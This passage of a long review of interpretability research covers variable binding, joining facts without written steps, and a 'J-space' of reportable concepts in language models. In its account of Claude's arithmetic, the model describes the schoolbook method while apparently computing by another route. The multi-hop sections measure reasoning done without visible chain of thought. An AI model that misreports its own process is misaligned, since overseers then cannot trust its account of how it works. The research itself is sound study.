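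The formula's vectors sometimes worked better than the model's own. For complicated sentences, the decoder that read the full stop in GPT-OSS's middle layer was right 71% of the time with the model's vectors and 96% of the time with the formula's. The researchers take this to mean that the model has a noisy version of the structure, which the formula cleans up. That seems plausible, because the decoder had learned only from the noisy vectors and must have learned the structure from them. But the formula gets each word and position directly from the sentence, so it can restore details that the model had lost, and its score doesn't measure how much the model's own vectors contain.

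### Tags for names and countries

Earlier work had found something like a binding mechanism in language models. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts in which Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and asked where one of them lives. The pairings were made up for each text, so the models could not have stored them in their weights and had to represent them in their activations.

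Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model attaches a tag, which they call a binding ID, to each name and each country. Alice and France get the tag for pair 1, and Bob and Thailand the tag for pair 2. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's. The tags are vectors, and the model simply adds them:

vector at "Thailand" = (Thailand) + (country tag 2)

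They estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many texts. Then they used it to exchange the tags in LLaMA 30B, leaving the names and countries themselves as they were. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer that the text supports:

| tags exchanged | question about the first person | question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 100% |
| between the countries | 0% | 3% |
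| between the names | 0% | 1% |
| between both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of tags reversed the pairings, and swapping both restored them. Random vectors in place of the tags had almost no effect. The tags are also not simply locations in the text, since the model's answers hardly changed when the researchers altered its position signals so that the two names traded places.

The mechanism appeared in every sufficiently large model from the Pythia and LLaMA families, and tags from one task also worked in others. The models handled one question-answering task differently, so this mechanism isn't the only one they use.

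Later studies differ on what the model looks up. According to *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), the prevailing view is that it uses the pair's number, so since Bob is in the second pair, it answers with the second country. The paper proposes two alternatives, a lexical mechanism that looks for the pair containing the word "Bob" and a reflexive mechanism that uses a pointer directly to "Thailand". The reflexive mechanism fails if researchers patch the pointer into a text where "Thailand" doesn't occur.

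### Rules about arbitrary words

Some tasks need a more abstract kind of role. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B puzzles such as this one:

lamp river lamp, stone card stone, piano frog …

The answer is "piano", because each group follows the pattern ABA. Other puzzles used the pattern ABB. The words were random, so associations between them couldn't help, but the model got 95% of the puzzles right.

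Yang and colleagues traced this to three groups of attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each compute their own set of proportions:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the words within a group. At the second "lamp", they attend to the first one and pass on its place in the group more than its identity. The word now counts as an A.
- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, look at how the earlier groups ended and predict that an A comes next.
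- Retrieval heads, in the later layers, find the word that is playing A in the current group and output "piano".

The researchers compared "lamp river lamp" with "river lamp lamp" to separate the role from the word. Both end in "lamp", but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. When they patched the outputs of the early heads from an ABB puzzle into an ABA puzzle, the model's preference shifted from "piano" towards "frog". Disabling the most influential heads in any one of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas disabling the least influential heads in the same layers did so only when almost every head was disabled.

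Ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it, were mostly different from the symbolic induction heads. The heads that produce function vectors, such as the vector for "opposite", were largely the same as the symbolic ones. This suggests that a function vector can sometimes act as a prediction about which role comes next.

The roles are not perfectly abstract, since the outputs of the first two groups of heads still contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might be why language models reason better about some subjects than others. They tested only one fairly simple type of puzzle, so it is unclear how much other reasoning relies on these heads. *Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* reports a somewhat similar sequence in an image network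 that receives questions in words. The network first separates scenes that contain the object in question from those that don't, then locates the object, then groups the scenes by answer.

### Learning to follow a chain

Llama had finished training before anyone examined these heads. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer themselves, so that they could observe binding as it developed. The network read programs of 17 lines, which included chains such as

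b = 8
q = b
z = q

and then had to give the value of a variable, here z. The answer could be up to four steps away, and other chains in the program served as distractions.

For the first 800 training steps, the network learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% when it began relying mostly on the digit in the first or second line. This was a decent guess because long chains tended to start near the top. Much later, accuracy rose again, eventually to more than 99.9% on new programs.

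To find out how the final network works, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of a chain and patched the resulting activations into the original run, one place at a time. The new digit's influence moved along the chain line by line through successive layers until it reached the variable in the question. One attention head handled both the second and third steps, so these steps share at least part of their mechanism.

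The vectors to the right of each equals sign stored the digit and the variable's name in different directions. Replacing only the 10 directions for the digit changed the answer as predicted in 92.17% of cases, and replacing only the 26 for the name did so in 87.08%. This is quite close to how a conventional computer's memory works, where a program can change the value at an address, or point to another address, without changing anything else.

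The network also kept its earlier guess that the answer was in the first line. When the guess was right, the digit still went straight to the output after the first layer, and the slower method took over only when the guess was wrong. In Nanda's addition network, by contrast, memorised material mostly disappeared once the general method was in place. Perhaps the two differ because guessing the first line often gives the right answer on new programs too, so training is less likely to remove it.

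The results explain how the network binds variables, but they are only indirect evidence about recombination, because the test programs came from the same generator as the training programs and the researchers did not withhold any combination of variable and position from training.

### The same adder for numbers and variables

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, did withhold combinations. They trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as

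c = 1, f = 17, a = 42, f + 19 = ?

where the answer is 36. Sums were modulo 59, and each operand could be a number or a variable. About 30% of the possible pairs of numbers never appeared together in training in any form. If 1 + 3 was on the list, then so was c + 3 whenever c was 1. Some variables also never appeared on one side of the plus sign. The variable b, for instance, was only ever the second operand.

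The trained network got 99.4% of the withheld sums right, and 99.6% of the problems with a variable in a new position. Exoo and colleagues could follow almost every step:

1. In the first layer, each number in an assignment attends to the variable just before it, so the vector at 17 now also contains a copy of "f". The final position, where the answer will appear, collects the two operands, "f" and 19.
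2. In the second layer, the final position looks for numbers whose attached variable matches one that it has collected. It finds 17. If an operand is already a number, the network uses it directly.
3. A feedforward network adds the two numbers, using the same kind of waves as the modular addition network.

The third step doesn't depend on where the numbers came from. Just before the feedforward network, the vectors for "f + 19" and "17 + 19" are nearly identical. When the researchers isolated this last part of the network and gave it every possible pair of numbers, it got 99.94% of the sums right. The network therefore uses the same adder for both kinds of problem, and it can add with a variable as soon as it can look up its value. This is structured knowledge in the report's sense, and the network also passed a test on withheld cases.

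Training followed the same division. The network first learned to add plain numbers, within about 5,000 steps. Accuracy on problems with variables then rose sharply between steps 5,300 and 5,400, as the lookup began to work. A fully general lookup developed last. Accuracy on the withheld positions caught up only after about step 14,500, and until then the network failed completely on some of them because it paid too little attention to one variable. In a second training run, the late difficulty involved a different variable.

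Training also had to include at least a quarter of the possible pairs of numbers before the network could add the rest. It had to include about one problem with two variables for every five with none before the network could solve two-variable problems reliably. The task was easier in one respect than the sequences of functions that Pruthi's direct models failed on, because the lookup always comes first and the addition second, so each part of the network has a fixed place in the order of steps.

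### Do these accounts agree?

In all the networks, researchers could change a part without changing its place, or change its place without changing the part, and the output usually changed to match. The mechanisms are also broadly similar. The network stores a label with a value and later finds the value by matching the label. The label depends on the task. It is the number of a pair for Alice and Bob, a variable's name in the programs, and a place in a pattern for the ABA puzzles.

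The mathematics looks different at first. Feng and Steinhardt's tags are added to words, whereas the DISCOVER formula multiplies fillers by roles. Addition would fail if both people had to share a single vector, because

(Alice + tag 1) + (Bob + tag 2) = (Alice + tag 2) + (Bob + tag 1)

But each name has its own vector at its own position in the text, so the names don't get mixed up. The same is true of the numbers and variables in *Assign and Add*. The full stop's vector has to describe a whole sentence, so it needs something closer to multiplication. The formula can also express an added tag. If every filler vector and role vector has an extra entry equal to 1, their product includes the filler and the role on their own, and W can pick out just those and add them. The two descriptions are compatible, and a network may well use addition when items have separate vectors and a more elaborate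 code when they share one.

The studies also disagree about where role information is located, and this disagreement is harder to reconcile. Feng and Steinhardt could reverse the pairings by changing the tags at only the names or only the countries. In GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues could usually replace a word by changing only its own vectors, but this was much less effective at moving the word to another role, which also required editing the vectors of later tokens. The models and tasks differ, and a sentence with a movable relative clause has far more structure than two people and two countries. Feng and Steinhardt also kept the later names and countries fixed during their edits, so their results show what the model reads from each word but not how a word's role affects later vectors. Running both kinds of edit on the same model and sentences would help to settle the question.

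## Can a network join facts that it learned separately?

The bindings in the last section, such as Bob living in Thailand or f equaling 17, all came from the prompt. But a language model learns most of its facts in training, often from unrelated documents. It might learn from one web page that Dallas is in Texas and from another that Austin is the capital of Texas. "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" is a two-hop question. Answering it requires joining the two facts through a middle term, Texas, that the question doesn't mention.

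As with Pruthi's sequences of functions, answering is much easier if the model can write down the intermediate result, here "Texas". To test whether a network can join the facts internally, researchers therefore make it answer immediately, without writing anything first. "Texas" can then occur only in the activations, and it has to appear early enough to leave some layers for finding "Austin".

### From Dallas to Austin

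Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". To find out how, they built a substitute model that replaced the feedforward neurons with 30 million features, many of which had a recognisable meaning. They then calculated how strongly the active features contributed to one another and to the answer.

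Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital, and these features and the Texas features together promoted "Austin". A direct route from Dallas to Austin, which did not go through Texas, operated alongside this two-step path.

These calculations describe the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues checked them by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other states' capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

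They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and noted which features stood for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A stored link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer. The second step evidently works on whichever state the first step supplies. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, although some needed a stronger push. (Swaps of this kind also work in the J-space, the small part of a model's activations that is poised to be put into words.)

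The Dallas circuit shows that a model can join two facts internally, but not how often it does so. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes.

### Facts that stay apart

A model can fail to use even a single fact in a new way. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained language models further on statements about invented people, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give Hawthorne's name than a random one. The problem also appeared with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. The model seems to store the link between two names in only one direction.

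Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found a similar failure, now known as the two-hop curse, with pairs of facts. They invented 693 pairs, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 pairs, the training data included both facts and the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer. For the other 243, it included only the two facts. Each question and answer appeared in 30 wordings, so that the models would learn the facts and not just particular sentences.

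After this training, four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, could recall the separate facts. They could also answer most of the withheld two-hop questions if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. For the two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the correct answers were no more probable than answers randomly swapped in from other questions.

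A transformer processes its layers in order, so it must find Hay before it reaches the layers that store Hay's birthplace. If facts were scattered at random across layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should have been around 50%. Balesni and colleagues still tried forcing the order by training the first facts into Llama's early layers and the second facts into later ones, but this did not help. They also rewarded the model during training for representing the middle term partway through its layers. It learned to do so for the training questions, but not for new ones.

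Other arrangements did work:

| source of the two facts | two-hop answers without written steps |
|---|---|
| both invented, in separate training documents | chance |
| both invented, in the same training document | above chance |
| both invented, supplied in the prompt | above chance |
| first invented, second real | about 20% correct |

Success with a shared document is weak evidence of joining, because the model can learn to link Russ to Showing directly. The last row is much stronger evidence. In one example, the model learned that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and had already learned who created Scala. No document connected Nadia with Scala's creator, so the model could not have memorised the answer. Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so a model that joined them perfectly would have scored roughly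 65%. Llama scored less than a third of that, but still clearly above chance.

Balesni and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it. If further training simply stored facts in an unusable form, the model should also have failed to combine a new fact with an old one.

### Practice with the second fact

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small network can join facts it learned separately. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on an invented world of 2,000 entities, each with 20 facts, such as the equivalent of "Barack's wife is Michelle" or "Michelle was born in 1964". The network trained on all 40,000 single facts and on many two-hop combinations drawn from a randomly chosen 95% of those facts. The other 5% occurred only as single facts.

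After about 14,000 steps, the network had learned its training data but had scored at most 9.2% on new combinations of the facts in the 95% group. Training about 50 times longer raised this score to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement is grokking, which also occurred in the modular addition network. Accuracy on combinations of the remaining 5% of facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

The delay also shrank when the training data contained more two-hop combinations for each single fact. With 18 combinations per fact, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished learning the training set. Adding entities while keeping the ratio of combinations to facts fixed did not shorten the delay.

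Wang and colleagues explain this by counting the entries the network has to store. The main experiment had about 7 training combinations for each fact in the 95% group, or roughly 270,000 in all. Memorising them along with the single facts takes about 310,000 entries. The general method needs one copy of each fact for the first step and at most one more for the second, so 80,000 entries are enough. Weight decay favours the method that needs fewer entries, as it did with addition.

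Patching activations at different stages of training showed that layer 5 divides the two steps. The layers below it find the middle term, and the layers above it use that term to find the answer. The upper layers therefore need their own copy of each second fact. Training pushes the network to make this copy only if the fact is the second step in some training combination. If "the capital of Texas is Austin" occurs only by itself, the lower layers can answer a direct question about the capital of Texas. But if a question asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the network reaches "Texas" at layer 5, and the remaining layers don't store its capital.

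The same kind of network could compare two entities by an attribute, such as age, even when it had never compared those entities in training. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the network stores and uses the facts. Neither age depends on the other, so the lower layers can look up both at once, using a single stored copy of each fact, and the upper layers only have to compare the two numbers.

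*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two-hop experiment but tested each step separately. In the table, a practised fact is one the network used in two-hop training examples.

| first fact | second fact | new two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| practised | practised | correct |
| single fact only | practised | increasingly correct, but later in training |
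| practised | single fact only | near chance |
| single fact only | single fact only | near chance |

Only the second fact needs practice, but the first step does require the network to represent the middle term consistently. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took the vector for an entity from a single-fact question and patched it into a two-hop question with the same entity as its middle term. Early in training, the network usually answered wrongly after the patch. Later it usually answered correctly, and this change coincided with its improvement on new questions. The network had learned to represent an entity in the same way whichever fact led to it.

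The second step is a problem because the upper layers learn to turn an answer into an output instead of looking up another fact. In a single-fact question, the answer is already present at layer 5, and Zhang and colleagues found that one fixed matrix could almost perfectly reproduce the remaining processing. In a two-hop question, the same layers have to combine the middle term with the second relation and look up a new fact, which the matrix reproduced much less well.

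Training the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as internal vectors instead of words, greatly improved accuracy, even though this extra training included no two-hop questions. A looped network also succeeded on all four kinds of question. It runs the same four layers twice and feeds the result of the first pass into the second, so a fact stored once is available for both steps. These results are good evidence for the explanation because both changes address the supposed fault without supplying the missing combinations.

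The failures and successes in Llama fit the same pattern. When both facts about Russ and Hay were new, the model had never used the second fact as a second step. When the second fact was about Scala, the model probably had, because ordinary text often mentions a programming language indirectly. The pattern may also explain why putting the second facts in later layers didn't help. Those layers had learned to start from the word "Hay", not from the vector the model forms for "Russ's spouse". Balesni and colleagues suspect such a mismatch, though nobody has tested it in their models.

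### When the middle term does not appear

A correct answer does not show that the network computed the middle term. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave language models 18 two-step tasks. One asks for the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word ("bogus" → "authentic" → "auténtico"), and another asks for the birth year of a film's director. Each prompt contained ten worked examples that gave only the starting term and the final answer.

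They first measured how often a model that could do both steps separately failed to do them together. For Llama 3, this compositionality gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, but it did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion. Models that reason in writing before answering did better. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation.

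Next, they looked for the middle term in cases where Llama 3 3B had succeeded. They used the logit lens, which treats the vector at an inner layer as if it were the final one and shows which words it would make most probable. On the Spanish task, the English opposite became prominent in the middle layers, before the Spanish word did. On the film task, the year appeared without any detectable trace of the director. Results could differ even between very similar tasks, such as adding 10 and doubling versus adding 100 and doubling.

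Most cases clearly fit one type or the other. Khandelwal and Pavlick scored the middle term by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 if it is the most probable word at some layer, 1/2 if it is the second, and so on. In 82% of cases, the score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Accuracy was only weakly related to this score, so both routes could lead to correct answers.

The arrangement of the model's word vectors was a much better predictor. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted a single mapping from the vectors of the starting terms to the output vectors of the answers, extending the idea of offsets between word vectors. When the mapping fitted well, the model tended to go straight to the answer; otherwise, the middle term usually appeared. The fit accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks (r² = 0.65), and the average across several other models was similar.

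A model that goes straight to the answer need not have memorised each pair, because one mapping can serve many inputs. But it then computes "birth year of the director" as a single operation, much as an image network might represent "small cube" as a single attribute, and it could not reuse half of that operation to find the director's nationality. The two-step route should therefore generalise better to new combinations, but Khandelwal and Pavlick did not test this. Some of the direct cases may also have contained a hidden step, because the logit lens can miss a middle term that the network stores in a form unlike its output.

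### Two hops, three hops and more

Large models, too, can recall an answer without joining the facts that lead to it. To reduce this problem, Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluded questions whose starting term and answer might have occurred together in training. One type of question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The year is the middle term, which links the two facts. When a model knew both facts separately, its success depended heavily on the kind of middle term. The best models joined 80% of the pairs linked by a country, but only 5% of those linked by a year.

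*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) uses questions whose intermediate answer is usually a number. ("No-CoT" means without a chain of thought, the written steps before an answer.) For example, which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died? Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The questions connect unrelated subjects, so a web page is unlikely to contain the answer. Always guessing the most common answer would score under 5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had learned 99.7% of the separate facts.

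Greenblatt also tried adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler. These tokens carry no information, but each gives the network another position at which to compute.

| model | two hops | two hops with filler | three hops | three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4, a much older model, answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's written reasoning in the usual way, so he discouraged it and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong. He estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated Gemini's scores.

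Greenblatt found that the models could add up several separately recalled numbers more easily than they could follow a chain with the same number of facts. This matches the difference Wang and colleagues found between comparison and two-hop questions, because a model can look up the numbers in a sum at the same time.

A single question can give a misleading picture of how well a model joins facts. In 2023, the researcher Leo Gao proposed asking models for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. (The answer is lead, since 76 + 6 = 82.) With filler, Gemini 3 Pro answered this correctly 80% of the time, but it scored only 36% on a set of similar questions.

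Later models have gone further. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, from September 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered all 1,000 questions on a lookup task with up to ten hops, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. This score isn't directly comparable with Greenblatt's, because a lookup task can supply its links in the prompt. In informal tests with newly written questions, Astra also joined four or five facts from memory in some cases, but not reliably. A looped design like the one that repaired Zhang's network could help explain the improvement, but this is speculative. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, who discusses looped transformers in connection with Astra, refers to "architecture rumors".

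Smaller models are slow to learn to join facts, even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test of models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of text. The test had seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three said that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and the last asked for a year. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%, and no model reliably did better. The largest runs began to show the ability, but it mostly disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added. Llama 3 8B did better than chance on a comparable test by Balesni and colleagues. It is the same size but was trained on about fifteen times as much text, which may explain the difference.

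### Hints scattered over many documents

A two-hop question needs one particular pair of facts, whereas in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a model could draw a conclusion from many facts that each give little information. They trained language models further on the distances from known cities to a city identified only by a code name. Suppose the unnamed city is about 5,800 kilometres from New York, 9,700 from Tokyo and 3,200 from Cairo. Each distance alone fits a circle of places, but together they point to Paris.

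No training document named the city, but after training the models could say that it was Paris and use this to answer other questions about it, without writing out any reasoning and without the distances in the prompt. In other experiments, models trained only on the results of individual coin tosses could say whether the coin was biased. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of an unknown function could define the function and compute it in reverse. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for more complicated structures.

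This looks harder than joining two facts about Russ and Hay, so it is odd that it worked when the other failed. The difference may come from what training rewards. A model that treats the code name as Paris will predict every distance better, so each document pushes the weights towards treating it that way. Nothing in the separate facts about Russ and Hay rewards the model for connecting Russ with Showing.

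In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Atticus Wang, Joshua Engels and colleagues later found that in many experiments of this type, the further training in effect added one constant vector to the model's activations, which pushed the model towards a general concept. Training such a vector directly had the same effect. These results support a fairly simple account, in which training finds a concept that the model already has and that fits all the hints, without the model working through them one by one. The concept is already connected to other facts in the model, which would explain why a model that has learned to identify Paris can also name the country.

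### Joining two orderings

Sometimes one new fact should change what a learner concludes about many old ones. In *Neural knowledge assembly in humans and deep networks*, Nelli, Braun and colleagues (2021) studied this in people and in a neural network. People learned the order of the objects in two unfamiliar sets, each set in its own context. They then received a little information about how the two orders were connected.

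Suppose the task had three objects in each set, and someone knew that A > B > C and that D > E > F. If they then learned that C > D, that one fact would determine all nine comparisons between the sets, including A > F, which they were never told.

Brain scans showed that the linking information quickly and substantially rearranged how areas at the top of the frontal and parietal lobes represented the objects. Nelli and colleagues got a network to do something similar, but they had to adapt its learning procedure, a form of gradient descent.

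Ordinary learning could fail here because learning the new fact can disrupt the old ones. Suppose a simple network stores the values 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, and the same values for D, E and F. The direct way to learn that C > D is to raise C and lower D, say to 2.5 and 1.5. This puts C above B and D below E, so both of the old orders are now wrong. Adding 3 to A, B and C instead gives the values 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, which make every comparison correct. If the network stored each value as the sum of a rank within the set and a level for the whole set, it could make this change by adjusting a single number.

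## Is this knowledge non-conscious?

People can learn how things are related without being able to say what they have learned. In 1967, the psychologist Arthur Reber asked volunteers to memorise strings of letters from an artificial grammar, a set of rules about which letters may follow which. He then told them that the strings had followed rules and showed them new ones. The volunteers distinguished grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones much better than chance but could say very little about the rules.

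The participants may not have learned the rules themselves. In 1990, Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau found that people who had studied only pairs of letters did nearly as well as those who had studied whole strings. Someone who remembers that X often follows T but never follows P can reject many strings that break the rules. People can often recall such pairs when asked. As with networks, accuracy alone could not show whether people had learned a general structure or stored many fragments.

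In *A map of abstract relational knowledge in the human hippocampal–entorhinal cortex* (2017), Mona Garvert, Raymond Dolan and Timothy Behrens looked for the structure itself in the brain. Volunteers watched a long series of pictures of objects, in which each object was followed by one of its neighbours in a hidden network. Later, the researchers scanned the volunteers' brains while objects from the network appeared in random order. Brain areas usually respond less to an item when they have just responded to a similar one. In the hippocampal–entorhinal system, this drop was larger for objects that were close together in the network, and the researchers could reconstruct a map of the network from it. The volunteers were not aware of the relationships between the objects.

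So people can hold structured knowledge that they cannot report. The study did not test whether participants could use the map in a new way, such as to find the shortest path between two objects.

### Carrying the 1

Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the Dallas circuit, also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the answer as near 92. Another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together the two paths gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

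Claude added numbers by one method and reported using another, so its knowledge of how to add was non-conscious in the functional sense. That knowledge was also structured, since the features that combine a 6 with a 9 were active in other settings, such as when Claude had to predict the year of a journal article from its volume number. Claude probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations and to add by predicting answers, and nothing in its training forced its explanation to match its method.

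People make similar mistakes about themselves. In their part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare the addition case with choice blindness, in which people fail to notice a mismatch between what they chose and what they got.

A model that cannot report its method may still have access to the results. When Claude Opus 4.5 answered "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7" without writing any steps, 21, 42 and 49 became prominent at successively later layers among the words the model was poised to say. Only what the weights produce on a particular input can become available for report, and the next experiments all concern such results.

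### Finding words the model has not said

Dehaene and Naccache helped develop global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars first proposed. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised systems that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. Information becomes available for report and reasoning when it enters a small shared workspace that all these systems can read.

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported something similar in Claude, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They began with reportability alone and looked for activations that make the model more likely to say a given word, either next or at some later point. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a tiny change at a middle layer affects the final layer, and averages the result:

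J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over 1,000 prompts and all positions t′ ≥ t

Here h(t) is the residual-stream vector at token t in the chosen layer, and h_final(t′) is the final vector at the same token or a later one. J is a grid of numbers. Each entry gives the average change in one number of the final vector when one number of the earlier vector rises slightly. To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by J and then apply the model's usual last step:

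word scores = softmax(W norm(Jh))

W is the model's fixed output matrix, and norm rescales the vector before W is applied. The logit lens, which Khandelwal and Pavlick used to look for middle terms, is the same formula without J.

A small example shows why J helps. Suppose vectors have two entries, and the final layer uses (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "web". Suppose also that the later layers, on average, exchange the two entries. If a middle layer contains h = (0.2, 0.9), then (leaving out the rescaling)

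without J: spider = 0.2, web = 0.9

with J: Jh = (0.9, 0.2), so spider = 0.9, web = 0.2

The middle layer stores "spider" in the second entry, and the logit lens misreads it because it assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates.

Averaging over many prompts mostly keeps directions that make a word such as "spider" more likely in general, rather than directions that might lead to it in only one peculiar sentence.

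Each token in the vocabulary therefore has its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. These vectors outnumber the dimensions, so a mixture of all of them could probably match any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. It is not a separate region of the network or a special group of neurons. An activation's J-space part is the point in the J-space nearest to it, and the rest of the activation is the remainder. The J-space part accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in activations. It had meaningful content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers.

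### Swapping one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens readout just before the answer. When they replaced the J-lens vector for "Soccer" with an equally strong one for "Rugby", Claude said it had thought of rugby.

This is not very surprising, because the lens picks out directions that lead to words. A more informative test is whether other information about the same concept would work as well. The researchers built a vector for each concept by recording Claude's activations on prompts such as "Tell me about lightning" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the vector into its J-space part, which typically held only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They repeated the swap with each part, scaling both changes to the same size.

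The researchers ran a similar test on two-hop questions. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer to 6. This time they built the concept vectors from prompts that implied the same middle term in different ways, and the J-space part accounted for about 10–15% of the variance.

| part of the concept swapped | reports: new concept among the top five answers | two-hop questions: new answer ranked first |
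|---|---|---|
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| remainder | 5% | 28% |
| remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row explains the result in the row above it. Changing the remainder sometimes caused later layers to write the new concept into the J-space, and when the researchers prevented this, the change lost most of its effect.

Swapping the middle terms took effect in layers about 17% earlier than swapping the answers directly, so the model seems to use "spider" before it computes the number of legs. This makes it less likely that the spider vector changed the answer only because it already contained part of the representation of "8".

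One J-space concept can also serve several purposes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that replacing "France" with "China" in a single edit changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If Claude stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one edit should have changed at most one answer.

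The swap worked less consistently in a wider test. Gurnee and colleagues used four kinds of concept (countries, months, animals and number words), with four questions about each. The expected new answer came first in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. The swap failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, as number words usually were. It worked best for countries. These results support a shared representation for some concepts, but the J-space doesn't control every answer.

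The model can also partly control what enters the J-space. When Claude was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the readout. When it was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared and then "seven". None of these words were in the copied sentence. Telling Claude to ignore a topic made the topic less prominent than telling it to think about the topic, but more prominent than not mentioning it. People similarly find it hard to keep a white bear out of mind when told not to think of one.

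### What carries on without the J-space

Claude can use grammar without naming it. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a text that called for an adjective next. When they asked for the next word, Claude supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the J-lens readout. When they instead asked which part of speech would come next, Claude used the same grammatical information, but this time "adjective" appeared in the readout at three positions in the same text.

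The researchers then compared tasks that depend on one piece of information. In one set of tests, Claude read a Spanish passage that never named the language, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. In another, the information was the length of a line of text, which Claude needs to track to break lines in the right place. The researchers replaced any count in the forties with one in the sixties.

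| information | task | before the swap | after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| language | continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| language | name the language | Spanish | French |
| language | name a famous author in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| line length | continue with similar lines | breaks in about the right place | no change |
| line length | state the length | 46 | 65 |
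| line length | give the first letter of the length | F | S |

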